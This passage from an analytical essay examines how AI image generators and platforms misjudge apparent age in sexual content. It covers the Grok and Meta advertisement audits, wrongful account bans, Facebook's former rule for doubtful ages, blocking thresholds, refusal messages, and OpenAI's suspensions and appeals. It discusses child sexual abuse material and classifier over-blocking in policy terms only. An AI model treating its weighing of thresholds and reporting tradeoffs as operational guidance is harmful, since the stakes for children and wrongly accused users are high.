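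These measures needed no age estimate, and they seem to have worked on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January, but it gives no equivalent figure for minors. Removal was slower. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the random sample were still accessible on 15 January.

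The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts found more serious material on a dark web forum, including criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. This discovery establishes that such images exist, but it can't show how often Grok produced them.

### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

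Meta reviews advertisements before they run, which makes them a useful test of its checks. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 332 advertisements containing CSAM that had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most used AI to turn a photograph of a child into a sexual video, and 298 promoted AI image or video apps. The advertisements reached more than 29,000 people in the European Union and 6,800 in the United Kingdom. Of the 332 advertisements, 262 also ran in the United States, where Meta doesn't publish viewer counts.

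The 332 can't be turned into an error rate, because the researchers searched Meta's public library of advertisements for this material and nobody knows how many similar advertisements Meta blocked or the researchers missed. The ages are more certain than in the Grok audits. The children ranged from toddlers to young teenagers, and the researchers traced several pictures to real children, including a 14-year-old, so those children's ages did not have to be guessed from appearance.

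Only one of the two findings that look like age errors could be one. The researchers reported 129 active advertisements to Meta, marking each as involving someone under 18, and Meta replied that 73 of them broke no rules. A mistake about age can't explain that reply, because Meta's rules also prohibit sexual advertisements that show adults. Its reviewers or software must have missed the sexual content or barely checked the advertisements.

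Meta had removed 183 of the 332 advertisements by 1 September, but the public notices for 113 of those didn't mention children. Some cited rules on adult nudity or adult sexual exploitation, and others gave only a generic reason. Where Meta cited an adult rule, it had recognised the sexual content but may have misjudged the age, or it may have chosen the label carelessly. Meta changed all 113 notices to child exploitation after the researchers pointed this out, which is better evidence that the first labels were wrong than an outsider's opinion would be.

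Meta did not respond to the researchers' request for comment, but it removed the remaining 149 advertisements within hours of receiving the findings. A month earlier, when the researchers had found only 53, Meta said many of them predated new AI technology for catching such advertisements at upload, but the researchers then found hundreds more.

### The performer who proved her age in court

Mistakes in the other direction usually come to light only when the person affected can prove them. In The Federal Lawyer (2010), Héctor Ramos-Vega, a public defender in Puerto Rico, described one such case, involving a client he calls Carlos. Carlos had bought pornographic DVDs at a flea market in Venezuela and was flying home to New York through San Juan when a customs officer searched his bag. The title of one film played on how young its performer looked.

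The customs officer, two federal agents and two paediatricians all concluded that the performer was a minor. Prosecutors charged Carlos with possessing and transporting child pornography, and he faced five to 20 years in prison. At trial, a paediatrician testified that she was "100 percent sure" the performer was under age.

The defence had found the performer through an ordinary web search. She showed the jury documents with her date of birth, identified herself in the film and testified that she had been 19 when she made it. She was 4 feet 10 inches tall and weighed 79 pounds. After she testified, the government moved to dismiss the charges.

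This account comes from the defence lawyer, but the most important facts, the documents and the dismissal, don't depend on his opinion. The case fits the experiments in which specialists took most youthful-looking adults for minors. Five people wrongly took her for a minor, which shows that agreement can be weak evidence. Their unanimity is less surprising than it sounds, because there would have been no prosecution if the first few had thought she was an adult.

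Carlos went free because American law depended on the performer's chronological age and she was easy to find. A less well-known performer might never have heard about the trial. If the film had shown a generated woman, there would have been no performer to testify. One case can't show how often this happens, and this one became known only because the defence succeeded.

### Accounts banned for child exploitation

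Wrongful bans are much more common than wrongful prosecutions. BBC News reported in 2025 (*Angry, confused and worried about police*) that more than 500 people had contacted it about bans from Meta's platforms, many of them over alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta often reversed a ban once the BBC asked about it.

The closest of these cases to an age error involves a 21-year-old woman in Texas whose account Meta banned. She suspected that Meta's software had reacted to a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because they look "a little bit younger". Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, and videos she sent to her younger sister from the account might have triggered the ban instead. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, without explaining why.

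Other cases suggest causes other than age estimation. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a flagged account devoted to a user's dogs. Meta later told the family, "We got this wrong." A restaurant owner in Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’* thought she was flagged because of a video in which she said of her staff, "love these kids". If she was right, the software misclassified her words, and even a perfect age estimator would not have prevented the error.

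Human review and appeals don't reliably fix these mistakes. The BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed and upheld the ban of a former teacher in London. Meta apologised and restored his account about a month later, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions. In July 2026 Meta disabled the account of a 19-year-old sports photographer who had nearly 20,000 followers and got most of his work through Instagram. It rejected his appeal, then admitted the error after a television station intervened, according to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026). Meta did not answer questions about the cause.

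Petitions, one of which has more than 65,000 signatures, are not a reliable measure of how many accounts were wrongly banned. People can sign without having lost an account, and those who did lose one may have lost it for another reason or been banned correctly. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct bans, which only Meta could supply. In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, but it did not say how many it later restored.

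Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, has raised "due process concerns" about how the company disables accounts. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that the board wants Meta to tell users which rule they broke and whether an automated system played a role. That would help, but to make age errors identifiable, Meta would also have to say which image it acted on and that it had judged someone in it to be under 18.

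### Facebook's rule for doubtful ages

Meta's human moderators once had the opposite instruction, to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure how old someone in a sexual image was. The instruction appeared in a training document for staff at Accenture, a contractor, which the New York Times obtained and reported on in *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?* (2022). Anirudh Krishna, a law student, had disclosed the practice a year earlier in the California Law Review, where he wrote that some moderators disagreed with it and called it "bumping up" adolescents.

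The rule mainly affected what Facebook reported. As Engadget explains, Facebook might remove a sexual image of an adult for breaking its own rules, but it would not tell the authorities. Facebook could therefore remove a doubtful image while the possible abuse behind it went uninvestigated. An image generator that allows adult content has no rule against adult sexual images to fall back on, so if it treats a doubtful image as showing an adult, the user gets the image.

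Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed and defended the policy. She said that a mistaken report could be "life-changing" for the user, that it was unclear whether the law would protect Meta if it reported a lawful image, and that too many useless reports would burden the system. American companies must report "apparent" CSAM, but the law doesn't define the word. Paul Ohm, a former federal prosecutor, thought it reasonable for a company's lawyers to favour privacy when no court had explained how to strike the balance.

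Critics replied that Meta was making a decision that belonged to investigators. The general counsel of NCMEC, which receives the reports, said companies should report any image that might involve a child and should not consider NCMEC's caseload. Police commanders added that a company can't know whether a report would help an existing investigation. The critics seem to have the stronger argument where a real child may be in danger, since investigators can look for evidence of age beyond the picture, which a moderator can't do in a few seconds. Their argument is weaker if investigators are too overwhelmed to look. An earlier Times investigation had found that the FBI could manage its caseload only by concentrating on infants and toddlers, so a doubtful report about a teenager might not have been investigated.

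Apple, Snap and TikTok told the newspaper that, unlike Meta, they reported any sexual image in which someone's age was in question. Dropbox, Google, Microsoft and Twitter declined to describe their practices. Meta acted as if a wrongful report were at least as bad as a missed one, while Apple, Snap and TikTok acted as if a missed one were far worse. The same picture could lead to a police referral on one platform and a routine removal on another.

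Meta's method of judging age made its rule riskier. Its moderators used Tanner stages, and Rosenbloom, who had objected to this use of them in 1998, told the newspaper that a child of 13 or 14 could be "fully developed" by that measure. Four former moderators said they saw images covered by the rule every day, and that they could get poor performance reviews for making too many reports outside the policy. No figure exists for how many minors the rule missed. But Meta made nearly 27 million reports in 2021, so even a small share of doubtful cases would be many images.

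It is unclear whether the rule still applies. In March 2026, Meta's head of child safety policy told a New Mexico court that the company overreported because of federal law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). State officials had called many of its tips "trash". One investigator testified that tips from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked essential images or text or described no crime (Newser, *US Child Abuse Investigators*).

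So Meta now seems much more willing to report. But a tip with no picture attached doesn't involve judging age, so these reports don't show what its moderators do with a sexual image of someone who might be 17. Meta doesn't appear to have announced whether it kept or dropped the 2022 instruction.

### Why the mistakes that outsiders find are a skewed sample

Even a perfect random sample of released images can't reveal a classifier's recall. Suppose Grok did post 23,338 sexualised images of minors. Users would have tried to make about 233,000 if its checks blocked 90% of such images, or about 26,000 if they blocked 10%. The audit is equally consistent with both rates because it doesn't count the blocked images.

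False positives are even harder to study because a sample of released images excludes the ones that were wrongly blocked. An outsider could request lawful pictures of adults and count the refusals, but a refusal might come from the prompt check, the sexual-content score or the age estimate. The outsider also couldn't see a blocked picture to judge whether the person in it looked like an adult.

This may be why it is so hard to find public complaints about misjudged ages from adult performers or users of image generators. Someone who loses an Instagram account at least receives an accusation to dispute, but a user whose picture never appears may assume that the service bans all such content, or may not want to discuss the request with a journalist. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the mistakes are rare. Results from OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o implied that its upload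 classifier labelled at least a fifth of adults in photorealistic images as children, and no comparable wave of complaints followed.

Auditors also have to judge apparent age, and they face the same difficulties as the services they audit. If an auditor uses Gemini, and both Gemini and the service's own classifier estimate that a figure who looks 16 is 20, the service releases the image and the auditor doesn't count it. Counting only obvious minors avoids most disputes but leaves out age-ambiguous images.

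A company could learn more by taking a random sample of the images it blocked and asking several people, working separately, how old each person looks. It would then know how often it had blocked images that nearly everyone would say showed adults. An outside auditor would struggle to do this alone because the sample would probably include images that are illegal to possess.

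## What the errors mean for adult-content policies

Companies that run image generators can't stop their classifiers from making mistakes when someone in an image looks close to 18. But a company's policy on adult content largely determines which mistakes its classifier makes and who they affect.

### Banning all sexual images

The simplest policy is to generate no sexual images of anyone. Stability AI, which created Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures, then withdrew Stability AI's core models from its generator. Google and OpenAI also keep their systems away from explicit material, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of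 Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The video company Runway starts earlier, by keeping sexual content of minors or adults out of its training data, according to McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026).

Since the age estimate hardly affects what a ban on sexual images blocks, the remaining errors come from the sexual-content classifier. A sexual image that it misses may show a minor, and its false alarms block requests for images such as swimwear advertisements and medical illustrations. Blocking adults' requests for lawful erotica is an intended effect of the ban.

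A company that bans sexual images still has to judge age. After blocking an image, an American company must decide whether to report it as apparent CSAM, as Facebook had to do with doubtful images. A mistake about age then leads to a missing or mistaken report instead of a released picture.

A company can commit firmly to child safety without banning adult content. According to OpenAI (2024), Civitai and Stability AI both adopted Thorn's child-safety principles in April 2024. Their policies on adult content later went in opposite directions.

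### Allowing adult content with a wide or narrow margin

A company that allows adult content has to decide how much doubt about age it will accept. Suppose a service generates 10,000 sexual images. The person looks 17 in 100 of them, 22 in half of the rest, and 30 in the other half. The sexual-content classifier recognises 95% of the images, and the age estimator is the hypothetical one used earlier, unbiased with a standard deviation of 4 years.

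| Policy | Blocked, of 100 who look 17 | Blocked, of 9,900 who look adult |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual images | 95 | 9,405 |
| Block if estimated age is under 25 | 93 | about 4,130 |
| Block if estimated age is under 18 | 57 | about 750 |
| Block only if a minor is more likely than not | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

In this example, a buffer of 25 protects minors almost as well as a ban and allows about 5,300 more images of adults. Its restrictions fall almost entirely on people who want pictures of young adults. If the estimator tends to overestimate teenagers' ages, or if half the images are anime, a ban could be much safer than the buffer.

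The rule in the last row, "Block only when a minor is likely," is less strict than it sounds. Images of adults are 99 times as common as images of minors here, so the estimated age would have to be below about 7 before a minor became more likely than not. The rule would still catch many small children in a service where they appeared, but almost no one who looks 17. A company that wants to block "likely" minors therefore has to specify whether it means a low estimated age or a high probability.

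Several services that allow adult content publish rules about apparent age, but none of the rules described here includes a threshold. JanitorAI, where adults chat with AI characters, is one of the more cautious services. According to its content guidelines, moderators consider how old a character's picture looks even when the description gives an age of 18 or over.

xAI's rules now carry the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, prohibits sexualising children, undressing real people and showing people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. It has no general ban on sexual images of fictional adults. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, International Business Times UK reports. The policy doesn't explain how to decide whether an imaginary human is an adult, so it is compatible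 with any of the thresholds in the table.

Civitai's chief executive called allowing mature content "an intentional choice", according to Fortune (2025). Its post *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes several layers of checks, including Thorn's CSAM detection and a game in which users rate images. Users submit millions of ratings a month, which Civitai treats as ground truth for improving its system. These ratings record how explicit a picture is but not how old anyone in it looks. If users also rated apparent age, and Civitai kept the spread of answers, the ratings could help with age-ambiguous images.

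### Separate rules for photorealistic and stylized images

Some character-chat services allow drawn characters but ban photorealistic and semi-photorealistic pictures, mainly to prevent deepfakes. Being stricter with realistic images makes sense for two reasons that rarely apply to drawings. Police may waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and a user may be altering a photograph of a real child.

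Although the stakes are lower for drawings, age estimators do worse on them. A service with a lenient rule for anime will therefore miss more characters who look like minors, and one with a strict rule will refuse many who look adult to people familiar with the style. Having separate rules also adds errors when the classifier that separates photographs from drawings is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 1 in 20 photorealistic images gets the rule meant for drawings, even if both rules work perfectly. Most of these would probably be semi-realistic computer graphics.

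Other companies make no distinction between real and invented people. Anthropic forbids developers from using its models to sexualise minors in any context, including fiction and role-play. iWantEmpire, a platform for adult performers, applies the same rules to AI-generated and animated content as to content showing real people.

### Only verified, consenting adults

iWantEmpire also requires AI-generated and animated content to resemble the account's owner or a verified performer, and nobody else, according to iWantEmpire's *AI-Generated and Animated Content* (2025). This brings back the chronological age that a generated person lacks. A youthful-looking performer can prove her age once, instead of depending on an estimator's verdict on every picture.

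Someone still has to judge whether the generated figure resembles the verified person, and the generator may make her look much younger than she is. In England, her real age would then be no defence. The subscription platform Fanvue addresses this by banning "baby face" filters, sexual content in school settings and captions such as "just turned 18", whatever the creator's real age.

A service could also compare the estimated age in a woman's verified photographs with the estimated age in her generated picture. If the estimates are 21 and 20, the edit has hardly changed her apparent age, even if she is 27. This would cancel out most of a consistent error, such as the one NIST found with Noah Kalina's self-portraits, but not the variation from lighting and pose. A picture of someone most viewers would take for a minor could still be illegal, even if the two estimates matched.

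This policy excludes images of wholly fictional people, and those are what most users of an image generator ask for. It also burdens performers, who have to give the company their identity documents and trust it to keep those documents safe. I find it the most convincing option for edited photographs of real people because it deals with consent as well as age.

### Should doubt lead to a block?

Child-protection groups generally hold that sexual images should be judged by how old the person in them looks. Someone who comes across a sexual picture of a person who looks 15 can't see the prompt, and neither can a child if an offender shows them the picture. On this view, a company should block when in doubt, since an adult loses very little when one generated picture is refused. NCMEC's general counsel took a similar position on reporting.

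The free-expression objection is that these small burdens fall repeatedly on the same people. Some adults are as small as the performer in the Puerto Rico case, and some growth disorders leave adults looking like teenagers for much of their lives. A service that makes sexual images of tall, full-figured women but refuses anyone built like these adults treats their bodies as if they belonged to children. Adult performers also worry because a rule written for generated people can be applied to photographs of them.

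Critics also fear that vague rules will suppress lawful art. When the crowdfunding site Kickstarter banned adult content in May 2026, it allowed "spicy" literature but prohibited "explicitly sexual" content without explaining the difference, according to Wargamer's *Major TTRPG marketplace Kickstarter bans lewd content in confusing new rules*. Wargamer warns that a ban on "exploitative" sexual content could be used against LGBTQ creators. A "looks too young" standard is at least as open to interpretation, although the Kickstarter dispute wasn't about age.

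Child-protection groups can reply that a generated picture portrays nobody in particular, so refusing it takes no work from any performer, and that real adults who look young can verify their age. This is a good answer to the performers if the service offers verification. It doesn't answer the complaint that small or disabled adults are left out of the pictures a service will make.

For photorealistic sexual images, I think the case for blocking when apparent age is in doubt is stronger, because wrongly allowing an image does much more harm than wrongly blocking one. But this argument assumes that a refusal does little harm to the person who asked. It no longer works if the refusal comes with an accusation of seeking CSAM, a suspended account or a police report. Doubt about apparent age can justify withholding an image, but it doesn't justify penalizing the person who requested it.

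### Operators who do not want adult content

Some companies avoid sexual content for reasons unrelated to children, and may not consider it harmful at all. OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In 2024 it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts", as quoted by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. He told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). TechSpot reports that the plan was to offer written erotica to verified adults, and that Altman said it would not make ChatGPT a porn generator.

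OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026) cites worries about social and reputational risks as a reason, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI wanted to focus on other products.

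OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban sexualising anyone under 18 and "non-consensual intimate content", but not consensual adult content. OpenAI's image models have stricter limits, and its September system card still counted some sexual pictures as violations. So when ChatGPT refuses to generate a nude picture of an obviously middle-aged man, it is probably because of what OpenAI wants its product to be rather than because of child safety.

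Civitai set its limits largely because of payment companies. Their pressure led it to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It later banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, citing new laws as well as payment processors (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). These changes seem to have helped. Civitai had doubted that it would ever get standard payment processing, but by late 2025 it had launched Civitai Green, a version of the site that takes cards through Stripe.

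Companies are entitled to choose what they sell, and one that doesn't want to host pornography needn't prove that it is harmful. Free-expression advocates reply that a few payment companies can impose the same choice on nearly everyone. A comic creator claimed that Kickstarter had dropped a project because it broke Stripe's rules, though Kickstarter had not answered Wargamer's questions about this. Whichever side is right, a company that blocks adult content for commercial reasons should not present the block as child protection.

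### One message for three different reasons

A service may block a sexual image because the person in it looks like a minor, because the classifier can't reliably classify the person as looking at least 18, or because the operator doesn't want adult content. Many services give users the same message in all three cases.

Kaiber's *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?*, a help page for a video generator, lists nudity, gore, celebrity names and national flags among the possible triggers. Stability AI has described a filter that blurs or stops anything "potentially illegal or inappropriate", a single category that covers both CSAM and ordinary nudity. On Google's developer forum, Terry_Mingle asked in *Image generation keeps failing with ‘Content blocked’* why the system kept refusing modest variations of a fashion model's picture. The user was told that Google treats images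 of real people as sensitive, a reason the words "Content blocked" did not convey.

When a refusal message is vague, someone who asked for a 30-year-old may suspect the service is accusing them of seeking CSAM when it simply doesn't allow nudity. Someone who did ask for a sexual image of a child can assume the request was blocked only for nudity, and so miss a warning that might have made them stop.

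It is worse when requests for adult nudity and CSAM count towards the same penalty. Under its *Content Moderation Policy*, the video company Luma AI blocks accounts that "accumulate NSFW moderation triggers". It reserves the right to consider the nature of the content, but if it only counted triggers, someone who kept requesting adult nudes would lose their account just as someone seeking CSAM would. Adobe separates the two more clearly. It limits adult content to areas with visibility controls, partly to spare users who might be sensitive to it. It covers the sexualisation of children in a separate policy, and users who upload such material lose their accounts.

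Combined categories also make the statistics misleading. Suppose a service blocks 10,000 images in three months: 8,500 because it doesn't allow adult content, 1,400 because the person's age is doubtful, and 100 because they clearly sexualise a minor. If it then starts allowing adult content and nothing else changes, total blocks fall by 85%. The company could announce a large drop in violations, and its critics could accuse it of abandoning child safety, even though it would still block the same 100 images that clearly sexualise a minor.

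The same total can hide a high error rate. If reviewers overturn 140 of the 1,400 blocks where age was in doubt, the service was wrong in at least 10% of those cases, but dividing the 140 by all 10,000 blocks gives a rate of only 1.4%. Mixed labels can also make the classifier less accurate. If engineers later use the blocked images as examples of minors, 85% of those examples will be pictures blocked for nudity, and the next version may learn to treat nudity as a sign of youth.

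Outsiders have little chance of correcting such figures. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI forbids adversarial prompting and requires official permission to circumvent its safeguards. Researchers might therefore need a company's consent before measuring its wrongful refusals of lawful adult pictures.

Recording the reason for each block would avoid most of these problems. One workable arrangement would be this:

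| Why the service blocked the image | What to tell the user | Effect on the account | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in it clearly looks under 18 | It broke the child-safety rule | Review of the prompt, then a penalty if the user was seeking this | Child-safety violation, once confirmed |
| The classifier can't tell | The service could not establish that everyone looks adult | None | Doubtful age |
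| The operator doesn't allow adult content | The service doesn't make sexual images | None, or a limit on repeated requests | House rule |

A user may have done nothing wrong even when the person in the image clearly looks under 18, because a generator can produce an image of a child from a prompt for an adult. That failure is the company's, so reviewers have to consider the prompt as well as the image.

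Companies might worry that specific refusal messages would help offenders learn how the filter works, but naming a category reveals much less than giving a score or an estimated age, and a persistent offender can learn something from any refusal. In the clearest cases, a company may also have to avoid alerting a suspect before it reports them. Neither concern justifies omitting the reason from the company's own records.

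### Regenerating, reviewing and reporting

A service can discard a doubtful picture from its generator and make another with an older-looking subject. The user still gets a picture, and nobody is accused of anything. According to 404 Media, Civitai introduced something similar years ago, an add-on that altered the model's output to prevent sexual images of minors. Nastia, an adult service, uses generation systems that "enforce an adult context by default" (Nastia's *Child Safety Policy* (2026)).

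Regeneration fails as a safeguard if the replacement doesn't look older. Suppose the generator keeps drawing people who look 17 and the classifier independently misses 40% of them, as the hypothetical estimator does at a threshold of 18. With one attempt, an image gets through for 40% of requests. If the service automatically tries up to three times, that rises to 78%, because each attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. A service should therefore make the subject look substantially older, limit the number of attempts and hold the replacement to a stricter threshold than the original.

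Doing this silently also causes problems. A user who wanted a realistic 21-year-old gets a picture of someone who looks 35, with no explanation, and young adults gradually disappear from the service's output. The company also loses a record of its generator's failures unless it counts the discarded pictures. If the user asked for a minor, supplying a sexual picture of an adult instead would hide an attempt that someone ought to examine. Regeneration makes sense only when the prompt gave no sign of seeking a minor and the apparent age of the person in the picture was in doubt.

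Human review works best on obvious mistakes, such as a flagged picture of a dog. McDowell reports that Runway's staff review everything the system flags. Larger companies may not be able to do this. OpenAI advises developers to have people review "high-confidence or high-severity signals". That is a sensible use of staff, but age-ambiguous images tend to get middling scores and may never reach a person. Reviewers can't reliably settle those cases anyway, so they should be allowed to answer "cannot tell" to keep the company from having to record a guess as a finding.

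Reporting rules differ between companies. Runway reports "confirmed" CSAM to NCMEC, OpenAI reports "apparent" CSAM and SpaceXSI reports "suspected" CSAM. If each company means what it writes, the same picture of someone who might be 17 could lead to a report from SpaceXSI but not from Runway. Comparing Runway's 516 reports in 2025 with another company's total therefore doesn't show which generator is safer.

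### OpenAI's warnings and 24-hour suspensions

OpenAI's published approach used to be much harsher. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025) stated that OpenAI's child-safety team reported all instances of CSAM, including requests for it, to NCMEC and immediately banned the accounts. Human experts reviewed a case only after a classifier had flagged it.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced the more gradual penalties described earlier, starting with a 24-hour pause. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), ChatGPT also warns users that sexualising minors causes harm even when the material is artificial, and offers specialist help to people who want to stop.

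It is unclear how far this replaces the earlier practice, because the usage policies that took effect four days later still commit OpenAI to reporting apparent CSAM and other child sexual abuse conduct to NCMEC. A first offence may therefore bring both a warning and a report. The length of the suspension is also less definite than the headlines suggested. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* found that OpenAI's help page mentions temporary suspensions "in some cases" and doesn't set a standard period of 24 hours.

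The system covers personal accounts on the web and mobile apps. It doesn't yet apply to business, education or healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the coding tool Codex or the desktop apps. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can see the warnings, but they have no account to suspend.

The case for warnings is that some people will stop if they are confronted early and offered help. OpenAI designed its approach with abuse-prevention organisations, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, whose helpline gets frequent calls from people referred by AI chatbots. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. A permanent ban removes this opportunity to intervene, and the person may move to an open model that shows no warnings.

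Gradual penalties also do much less harm to people flagged by mistake, who lose a day's access instead of their account. But the warning is still a serious accusation, and it directs an innocent user to services for people who are sexually attracted to children. The reported results don't measure how often this happens, because they describe OpenAI's new image classifier and not the company's warnings.

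OpenAI could reduce the harm by reserving these warnings for requests that clearly seek a minor. If someone asks for a 25-year-old and the generator draws a person who looks 17, the output check should block the picture without warning the user.

### Appeals

A user who thinks a suspension is wrong can appeal through a link in the notification email. Access isn't restored while the appeal is pending, so a one-day suspension may well end before anyone decides the appeal. The decision still matters, because a second flag can bring a heavier penalty. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says OpenAI will reverse the enforcement action after a successful appeal. The reversal is a real remedy only if it erases the violation from the user's record as well as ending the suspension.

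Users may also struggle to contest a flag. ChatGPT hides the flagged conversation from the account's history and the user can't reopen it, so someone who wants to show that they asked for an adult no longer has the prompt. There are good reasons to hide these conversations, but OpenAI could solve this problem by giving the reviewer the full conversation and telling the user which message or image caused the flag, and whether the problem was the stated age, the apparent age or something else. OpenAI currently says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons.

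Two unverified complaints on OpenAI's forum illustrate the difficulty. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a novelist reports losing an account over CSAM rules while writing erotic fiction in which every character in a sexual scene was at least 22. The novelist says the appeal was rejected instantly. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user suspects that the system reacted to instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. Both cases involve text, so a better age estimator for images would not have helped either person.

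OpenAI has separate appeal routes for warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. If it published how many appeals of each kind it received and how many succeeded, broken down by the reason for the original flag, outsiders could see whether doubtful ages cause more wrongful penalties than other mistakes. The success rate would still not be a false positive rate, because some innocent people would never appeal. OpenAI would get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of all penalties, appealed or not.
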